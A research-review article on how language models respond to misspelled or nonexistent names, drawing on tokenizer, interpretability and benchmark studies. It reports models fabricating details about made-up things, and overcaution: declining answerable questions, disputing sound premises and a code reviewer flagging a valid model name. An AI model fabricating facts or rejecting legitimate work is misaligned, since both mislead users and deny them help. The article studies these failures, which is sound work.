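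These are individual cases, so they can't show how often assistants deny real things. Outdated records also cause errors that involve no denial. RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Users can find that mistake by looking up "Francis", but they may stop looking if an assistant tells them that something doesn't exist.

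### What a lookup adds

Searching the web or a database can put the missing row back into the calculation. Some entity linkers already do this, including one described by Sevgili and colleagues that sends misspelled names to the Wikipedia and Google search engines to find more candidates. If a search for "Aviatar" turns up Lufthansa Technik's platform, the film's share falls from 99.6% back to about 1.5%.

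A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because how much it lowers the odds that the thing exists depends on how likely the search was to find it if it did. Suppose an unfamiliar name is equally likely to belong to a real thing the assistant doesn't know or to a nonexistent one. The search finds 90% of real things of this kind and returns a convincing false match for 2% of nonexistent ones. A match then raises the probability that the thing exists from 50% to about 98%, and an empty result lowers it to about 9%. But if the thing would be a small local business, and the search finds only 30% of those, an empty result still leaves about a 42% chance that it exists.

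Failing to find a name is much stronger evidence that nothing fits it if the list searched is complete. Cursor's code reviewer could have checked Anthropic's own list of model names and found that "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" was valid. If the name had been missing, a warning would have been reasonable. There is no complete list of planned films, bands that have played one concert, or people called Scott Young.

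*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of what models believe about real, fictional and made-up things, searched the web for each made-up name and found no matches. This is a sensible way to avoid accidentally choosing a real name, though it can't rule out something too obscure to appear online.

A match can also be misleading, since people and programs can write about things that don't exist. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) measured how often models recommended nonexistent entities after language models had written posts promoting them. GPT-5.5 recommended them 35.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 15.3% of the time when working from the evidence they already had. When the models searched again, the rates fell only to 30.1% and 13.1%. Several pages that repeat one planted claim add little evidence beyond the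 first, so an assistant needs to check where a match comes from.

### Why searching can make models answer too readily

Searching also changes how often a model withholds a direct answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. For the unanswerable half, they measured abstention, which they defined as withholding a direct answer, including by saying "I don't know", disputing the question or asking for clarification.

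With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. On questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, correct abstention fell from 69.6% to 60.7%.

Much of that last drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. Without it, the average falls only from 67.8% to 64.1%. Two models, Kimi-K2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, improved slightly. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the false premises include mistakes about familiar things like tigers, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a current assistant would handle an unfamiliar name.

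The study's explanation does apply to names. Xie and colleagues sorted the retrieved documents by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that the question had none. When a search returned only supporting documents, the six models in this test abstained correctly 16% to 20% of the time. When it returned only documents indicating that there was no answer, they did so 89% to 99% of the time. But such documents made up just 13% to 22% of the search results for unanswerable questions. Hardly anyone writes a page saying that there is no film called *Aviatar*, so a search for the film on the joke poster will mostly return pages about *Avatar*.

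Xie and colleagues tried to fix the imbalance by adding ten artificial documents per question, each indicating that the question had no answer. Average abstention accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low in the results or because the ordinary ones outnumbered them. Telling the models that they could decline to answer worked better, raising abstention accuracy to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions slipped from 71.4% to 69.9%.

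## What happens inside a language model when it reads a misspelled or unfamiliar name?

Before a language model processes a name, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and passes the model a number for each one instead of the letters. Common words and names often have their own token, while rarer strings are split into several. For example, a tokenizer might have a single token for "Avatar" but cut "Aviatar" into "Av", "iat" and "ar". Although the two names differ by only one letter, the model receives two sequences with no token in common.

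### Putting the pieces back together

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, around 30 in many of the small models that researchers study. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a representation, which every layer updates. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called the MLP transforms the information at each position.

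Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how well Meta's Llama 2 7B can rebuild a word from its pieces. They took words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", and split them in arbitrary places ("ca" and "ts"). Near the middle of the model, the representation at the last piece was closer to the original word than to any other word for over 80% of the words. When they instead added, dropped or swapped letters, only about 40% of the misspelled words matched the original at the best single layer, though 66% matched in at least one layer.

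Kaplan and colleagues also found that the model represents real words differently from nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real ones. Using these representations, a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart with 89% accuracy. The model's representation of a misspelled name could therefore resemble that of the intended name while also marking the string as unfamiliar.

The model starts rebuilding a word from its pieces very early. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found that attention in the second layer sends a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece. In the same Llama model, "po" and "or" produced a good representation of "poor", while "err" and "or" produced a bad one of "error". Copying the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run shifted the model's later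 representation towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful reconstruction.

Where the tokenizer splits a word also matters. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* had started a new word. Two typos, each one letter from the right spelling, can therefore have very different effects depending on how the tokenizer splits them. Busigin and Pinter needed a one-token version of each word for comparison, so their results don't cover names that the tokenizer always splits.

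### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons that help models cope with typos. They gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). Then they inserted a random letter or digit into an important word in the definition, producing strings like "youneg". They also split the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the misspelled one, to separate the effect of the typo from the effect of the extra tokens.

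They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos, which they called "typo neurons". The table shows how often Google's Gemma 2 2B gave the right word with these neurons off.

| Gemma 2 2B | Correct spelling | One typo |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 86% |
| Random neurons off | 98% | 87% |
| Typo neurons off | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the typo neurons hurt performance at least as much on text without typos as on text with them, so these neurons must also have a more general function. Larger models depended on them less. With one typo in the input, Gemma 2 27B was right 95% of the time with its typo neurons on and 91% of the time with them off.

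All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, where Tsuji and colleagues think the model uses the wider context to fix typos. If they're right, a mention of blue-skinned aliens might help those layers connect "Aviatar" with *Avatar*. But they tested typos only in the ordinary words of definitions, not in names.

Repairing a misspelled name seems to depend more on what the model has learned about that particular entity. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tested models on a table of hospital data with errors in names and other identifying entries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired these entries with an F1 of 0.88 out of 1. When invented syllables replaced the real names, its repair score fell to 0.16, although it still detected the errors with an F1 of 0.73.

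### Entity cells for famous names

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that give a model access to what it has learned about one entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to a person's own grandmother.

Their main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, and 200 popular entities. For each entity, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", measured every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, and compared each neuron's activity with its usual activity on 399 general prompts. Each neuron's score was the square of its average activity divided by the standard deviation, so a high score meant the neuron responded strongly and consistently. The top-scoring neuron became the candidate cell. For 99% of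 the entities, it was in the first six layers, although the search covered all 28.

A neuron can respond to a name without affecting the answer, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they suppressed each neuron by multiplying its activity by a negative number. Suppressing the Barack Obama neuron cut the model's recall score for facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed, meaning that suppressing each one damaged recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model more generally.

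In the second test, Yona and colleagues activated a cell when the name was absent. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average representation of an entity, and then switched on the cell for the entity in the original question, such as Obama. They counted a success if the start of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, activating the right cell succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated either no cell or another entity's cell. They chose the best activation strength for each entity, which they note could make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

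They then tested misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama", and most led to the same top cell as the correct name. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further to follow instructions kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, so the cells also exist in a model more like an assistant.

These results may not apply to most names or most models. The study covers only popular entities, and the clearest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B. In four models from other families, only 33 to 40 of the 200 candidate cells passed the suppression test, and different forms of a name led to exactly the same cell only 30% to 50% of the time. In the Llama and Mistral models, 5 of the 40 remaining cells passed the activation test.

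"Avatar" is one of the 200 names. Its candidate cell is in Qwen's third layer, but it failed the suppression test, so even this famous name doesn't have a confirmed cell. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, which are also on the list, have the same top cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the measurement was at the last token, which may explain the overlap. Still, a famous entity's cell can respond to a similar name for something else, as could happen when the engineer types "Aviatar".

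### How a model registers that a name is familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general signal that a name is familiar, whatever it refers to. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

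One component was active mainly for known entities and another mainly for unknown ones, across all four types. Each corresponds to a direction, a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to the model's representation to strengthen the signal. Ferrando and colleagues did this with 100 questions about unknown entities:

- Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time.
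- Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced how often it declined.
- Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often.

In individual examples, the unknown-entity direction made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, and the known-entity direction made it fabricate details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The researchers found that the unknown-entity direction works partly by weakening the attention that normally carries facts from the entity's name to the answer.

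The signal reflects what the model has learned, so it can't distinguish a real thing the model doesn't know from one that doesn't exist. The unknown-entity component was also more active for real songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

Strengthening the unknown-entity signal in Gemma 2 2B produced several of the possible replies to a near-miss name. Without intervention, the model answered that the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin, though it had no reliable knowledge of him. As the researchers increased the signal, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him, then requested "the correct spelling", and then answered about "Leo Barnhart", whom it called a professional soccer player. The last two replies came at strengths well above the researchers' normal range and included stray characters, so they may reflect a malfunction more than the model's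 usual way of handling names.

### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced connections between features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One group, the "can't answer" features, promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

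The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model didn't recognise, and compared this with the same question about Michael Jordan. They then changed the features directly:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
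| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline to answer |

Lindsey and colleagues did not expect the last result. They also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, so they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention.

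### When the signal to hold back is too weak

Later work has looked more generally at what makes models withhold an answer. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared pairs of nearly identical questions in which only one gave the model a reason not to answer. For ambiguity, one question might ask when "the film *Casino Royale*" came out, and the other might specify "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*". For missing knowledge, they replaced a real entity with a fictional one. A third set contained harmful requests. For each reason, they took the average difference in the model's activity between the paired questions as an abstention direction.

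In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding these directions generally made the model abstain more often, and subtracting them made it abstain less. The model had confidently given a wrong answer to a question about a bill on the Pledge of Allegiance, but with the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. Subtracting the direction for harmful requests made the answer to another question worse. The model had been uncertain about Susie Trenton, a made-up film character, but now it invented an actress who played her.

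The ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.163, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Asking a clarifying question and saying that a name is unknown may therefore depend on largely separate signals. The researchers tested only two small models, and they counted both kinds of reply as abstention in their evaluation.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why a model can register that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. They took the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive result meant the model leaned towards answering. The sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

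Across ten models, this measure generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but 27% of the unanswerable ones still had a positive result. The parts of the model that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and the later parts that favoured abstention often couldn't reverse their effect. Strengthening the abstention parts up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised abstention on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with a thousandfold increase, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary information, so the study doesn't directly test near-miss names.

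### Can a near-miss name switch off "I don't know"?

Together, these findings suggest how a model might go wrong. "Aviatar" could activate what the model has learned about *Avatar*, and that familiarity could suppress the default "can't answer" response before the model registers that the name is different. Researchers have tested parts of this chain in different models:

| Possible step | Evidence so far | What these studies leave untested |
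|---|---|---|
| The misspelled name activates the famous entity | Most variants of "Barack Obama" reach his cell in Qwen2.5-7B | Whether this happens for most famous names, or in current assistants |
| The famous entity activates familiarity features | Correctly spelled famous names do this in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Whether misspelled names usually do it too |
| Familiarity suppresses the "can't answer" response | Direct changes to features or directions support this in both models | Whether a near-miss name produces a strong enough effect |
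| The model answers about the famous entity or fabricates | Artificially increasing familiarity can cause fabrication | Which of these a near-miss name causes, and how often |

Some examples from Ferrando and colleagues go against the second step. "Michael Joordan" activated Gemma's unknown-entity component, while "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity one. "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" also activated the unknown-entity component, though they resemble a famous film and a famous song. These examples aren't a systematic test, but they show that a small change to a famous name can be enough to make it register as unfamiliar.

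That doesn't rule out the first step. A misspelling could activate the famous entity in an early layer and the unknown-entity component in a later one, and the reply might depend on which signal is stronger. If the model retrieves facts about *Avatar*, it could silently correct the name. If the name only seems familiar, the model might make up an answer, as Claude did with Karpathy's paper.

None of these studies traces a near-miss name from its tokens to the reply. Researchers could test this directly by changing many names, both famous and obscure, one letter at a time and giving each version to the same model. For each version, they would record the entity cell, the familiarity features and the reply. They would also need some altered names that belong to other real things, such as Aviatar, to see whether the model treats a correct name differently from a typo.

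## What do current models do when the thing does not exist?

The question "Who made Aviatar?" assumes that Aviatar exists, so if it doesn't, the question has no correct direct answer. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and since the 1970s researchers have studied how computers should respond to false ones.

### From database queries to false-premise questions

In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, Kaplan (1978) gives a test for presupposition. If a question presupposes something, every direct answer to it implies that thing. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, because "Tuesday" or any other day implies that he does. By the same test, "Who made Aviatar?" presupposes that Aviatar exists, but "Does Aviatar exist?" doesn't, because the answer can be "no".

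Kaplan was interested in people who typed questions into databases without knowing exactly what was in them. In one hypothetical exchange, a user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the program returns an empty list. The user needs three more questions to find out that the university didn't run the course that term. All the program's replies are correct, but a helpful reply would have corrected the user's assumption straight away.

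Kaplan's own program, CO-OP, did this by checking the parts of a question. Given "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it first ran the whole query. If nothing came back, it looked up smaller parts, such as "Linguistics courses", to find which was empty. It could then reply "I don't know of any linguistics courses". This works like an unknown-name reply, and it allows for courses that exist but are missing from the database.

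A language model can't look up the parts of a question in its own records, so researchers have to test how it responds to false premises. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators used the most popular reply to judge whether each question contained a false presupposition, and about a quarter of the questions did.

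When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the false presuppositions by type, only 6% concerned existence, as in a question about what takes up the "missing" 70 gigabytes on a hard disk. Most were mistakes about familiar things, such as the belief that power plants store electric current. So researchers have had to make up names to test what models do when a name refers to nothing.

### Making 62,411 names for nothing

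*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places.

They made the terms by replacing half the words in real terms from medicine, science and law. Some replacements were real words, and others were blends, such as "entermolecule", from "enteric" and "macromolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made the other names by combining common patterns with rarer words. "Battle for Wagner", for example, combines the pattern "Battle for" with the rarer word "Wagner". Another of these names is "Delta Air train crash".

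This produced 109,573 names. Jung and Gonen then searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared even once. More than a quarter of the names their program put together were therefore already in use. The researchers also removed names that repeated the same pattern too often, which left 62,411.

Some of these names may still belong to real things, especially since Dolma's data ends in 2023. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web for a sample of 2,260 names, it flagged 104 as real. Excluding those 104 barely changed the results.

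The researchers put the names into questions about whether the thing exists, what it means or refers to, and when and where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as fabrication if the reply treated the thing as real without enough caveats, and as abstention otherwise.

### Asking whether it exists or what it means

The full test covers 23 models, but only six, all fairly small, answered questions about every name. On average, those six fabricated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what the name meant. The table shows how much the models differed.

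| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Average of all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presupposes that the thing exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because "When was it?" also presupposes existence, yet Llama fabricated in only 1.4% of its replies to date questions, compared with 10.0% for questions about existence itself. The researchers think it also matters how specific the answer has to be. A date is either known or not, whereas a model can work out a plausible meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" from the words. "Who made Aviatar?" is more like a date question,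 since it asks for one particular name.

The newest models in the study are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They answered questions about a smaller sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 other names, with these fabrication rates:

| Model and type of name | Exists? | Meaning? | Date? | Place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, terms | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, terms | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
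| Gemini 3.5 Flash, other names | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, other names | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

Both models rejected more than 90% of the names when asked directly whether the thing existed. But when asked what the made-up terms meant, Gemini 3.6 Flash explained about four in ten of them. It also did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight comparisons, so a newer version isn't necessarily better at this.

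### Size, specialist training and reasoning

Larger models don't reliably fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of fabricated meanings for made-up events, works and places fell from 31.0% for the smallest model to 9.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 23.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 50.9% of the made-up terms, compared with 26.4% for one with 8 billion, though the larger model comes from a later release and may differ in other ways.

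*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that model size had almost no effect on how well models abstained across a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

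Specialist training had mixed effects in Jung and Gonen's study. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B gave fabricated answers for 47.2% of made-up medical terms, down from 90.1% for the general version. But a medical version of Mistral 7B fabricated more often than the general one (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did a legal version on legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%).

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can still explain made-up terms as if they were real. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used little reasoning, it wrongly accepted only 4.1% of made-up terms when asked whether they existed, but it explained 54.8% of them when asked what they meant. With more reasoning, it explained 41.0%. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the model ran out of space before finishing about a fifth of the replies with more reasoning, and Jung and Gonen counted only the finished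 ones.

For a cleaner comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues tested two reasoning models against the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning versions were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. However, OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

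### Made-up names that resemble real ones

Jung and Gonen also found that the more a made-up name resembled the real one it came from, the more often models fabricated details about it. The correlation was weak (0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but it was positive in all seven models they analysed.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows a larger difference, using two kinds of made-up name. The researchers made the first kind by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, as in "Penapis lusitanica". For the second kind, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO. The table shows how often some of the tested models treated these things as real.

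| Model | Mixed from real names | Invented by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |

The mixed names fooled every model in the table more than three times as often. Their resemblance to real names is a likely reason, but the subjects differ too. An unfamiliar Latin name is more likely to be real than an unfamiliar printer brand, because there are so many obscure species.

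Neither study was designed to test famous names with one letter changed. Their results make it plausible that a model would fabricate more about "Aviatar" than about a name unlike any real one, but the model is also much more likely to recognise "Aviatar" as a misspelling than to guess what "Penapis lusitanica" should have been.

### Corrections that users can and can't see

A model that notices the resemblance can suggest the real name. Jung and Gonen count "I think you might mean *Avatar*" as abstention, along with "I don't know" and requests for more context. That makes sense for a test of fabrication, but you can't tell from a low fabrication rate whether a model suggests corrections or simply declines to answer.

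Silent corrections are harder to find. Jung and Gonen looked at 3,656 fabricated replies that didn't repeat the question's exact name. Of these, 1,828 used a very similar name, such as "Avatar" for "Aviatar", with an edit distance of at most about a fifth of the name's length. Only 327 of those similar names appeared in Dolma. The rest didn't appear there either, so the model had replaced one apparently nonexistent thing with another.

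The researchers inspected 97 of those 327 replies, which covered 50 concepts. For 25 of the concepts, the model rewrote the name without changing what it referred to, as when "constantflow element" becomes "constant flow element". For 20, it switched to a different concept. The researchers couldn't decide about the other five. Even if all 327 replies counted as abstentions, the average fabrication rate would fall by only 0.45 percentage points.

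These figures don't show how often models silently correct names in general. The search left out any reply that repeated the user's spelling, so it would have missed "Aviatar is a 2009 film by James Cameron". It also couldn't reliably measure changes to less similar names, such as when a model is asked about "deathinducing excitation" and describes the death-inducing signaling complex. And most of the made-up names don't resemble a famous name that a model could switch to, whereas typos usually do.

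A reply can also state that a name is unknown and then add something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. They checked these claims online and found false information in 11 of the 23 replies (17.2% of all 64). For "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B said this wasn't a widely known incident but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport, which the researchers marked as fabricated.

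### Models that also doubt real things

A model could avoid all fabrication by saying "I don't know" to everything. Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which were among the models that abstained most on made-up names, also tended to abstain more on common real things.

Besides asking models about made-up names, Bang and colleagues asked them 5,000 factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and recorded how often each model declined.

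| Model | Declined questions with an answer | Treated nonexistent things as real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 83.5% |

The models that rarely declined real questions usually accepted more nonexistent things, though the trade-off isn't fixed. Claude 3 Sonnet and the largest Llama declined about the same share of real questions, but Claude accepted more than five times as many nonexistent things.

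Declining a question that Wikipedia answers isn't always a mistake, because the model may not have learned the answer. In the engineer's case, Aviatar is real but the model has no record of it. Jung and Gonen compared made-up names with rare real ones, which appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across models and question types, abstention on made-up names correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare names, but only at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. A model that is good at rejecting made-up names is therefore likely to reject some obscure real ones too.

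Telling a model to look for false premises can make it dispute sound ones too. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, all from CREPE. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly disputed a false premise. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen 2.5 7B did worse, disputing 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

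Wagner got better results by using signals inside Llama to choose which questions got the extra instruction. The model then disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. It missed more of the false ones, but its objections were right much more often.

### Why the same model gets such different scores

Four of the six models that answered questions about every PhantomBench name also took part in HalluLens, and all four fabricated more there.

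| Model | PhantomBench, all questions | HalluLens, nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.5% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.9% | 86.4% |

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Bang and colleagues used open-ended requests and stated what kind of thing the name referred to, as in "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Jung and Gonen's average includes questions about existence, which make it easy for a model to say no. Their made-up events and works may also have been easier to doubt, since two human raters found a sample of them less specific than rare real names.

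Scores vary even more when the tests cover different kinds of false premise. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) gave 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something nonexistent, to the on-device language model that Apple offers app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The Apple model fabricated an answer to 69.1% of them, compared with 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B. The same Gemma model fabricated answers about 90.1% of Jung and Gonen's made-up medical terms.

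The Apple model declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions but refused to summarise 18.4% of a set of harmless texts, so it wasn't simply answering everything. The comparison with the other models has a weakness, because Pandey and colleagues counted a fabricated answer only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 out of 100 or higher. Apple's model gave ratings of about 99 almost regardless of whether it was right, so the rule excluded none of its fabrications. Another model could have made up an answer with a confidence of 70, and it would not have been counted. The grading program also looked for set phrases, so it could have missed an unusually worded objection.

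Pandey and colleagues reduced the Apple model's confident fabrication on 76 false-premise questions from 75.0% to 2.6% by generating five answers to each question and abstaining if they differed. But the model then answered only 28.2% of ordinary factual questions, although its accuracy on the ones it answered rose to 82.8%. The method relies on made-up answers varying from one attempt to the next, so it wouldn't catch a silent correction if all five answers to "Who made Aviatar?" were "James Cameron".

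An unfamiliar name also gives a model some sign that a premise is false, which a false claim about something familiar, such as power plants, doesn't. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in only 7.3% of its replies about made-up names, but in Wagner's test it went along with false beliefs about familiar things every time. Wagner also measured how well a small Gemma model's confidence in its answers separated good questions from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.90 for questions about real and invented countries, because the model was less confident about the invented ones, but about 0.5 for the CREPE questions. A near-miss name could have either effect, depending on whether the model treats it as unfamiliar or as the famous name it resembles.

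### Results from frontier models

PhantomBench has no results for Claude or for the main models behind ChatGPT, and HalluLens tested versions of them from 2024. More recent figures mostly come from broader tests of whether a model challenges a false premise.

Anthropic publishes one such figure in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* notes that a caption in the card calls the 80.0% a "Dishonesty rate", apparently by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 challenged 77.2% of false premises, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). These models let through roughly a fifth to a quarter of the false premises in Anthropic's test, but the scores don't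 separate premises about nonexistent things from other false premises.

*BullshitBench v2* is closer to the problem of made-up names. Some of its 100 nonsense prompts ask about a plausible-sounding framework that doesn't exist. Three language models judge whether each reply challenges the nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, until the second half of 2025, models from every developer accepted such prompts at least half the time. Claude models then began to challenge more than 70% of them.

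Arena, a platform for comparing models, found that Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other developer's models. Extended reasoning made the results worse for most other model families, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had found with older models. Arena concludes that the ability depends on training, since neither size nor reasoning produces it automatically.

Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude abstain when asked about made-up names, probably because the search found nothing. They didn't measure the effect, and it may not carry over to near-miss names, since a search for "Aviatar" can return many pages about *Avatar*.

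## When does changing a name do harm?

An assistant that took every name exactly as typed would fail people who mistyped one, and typos already make language models less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models on questions in 12 languages with typos added. Their program imitates human typing by, for example, replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours and swapping two letters only if different hands type them.

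The average score of Alibaba's Qwen models on a reading test fell from just over 50% to about 45% with one typo per ten words. On maths problems, their average fell from about 40% to about 27% with seven typos per ten words. Larger models did better overall but also lost accuracy.

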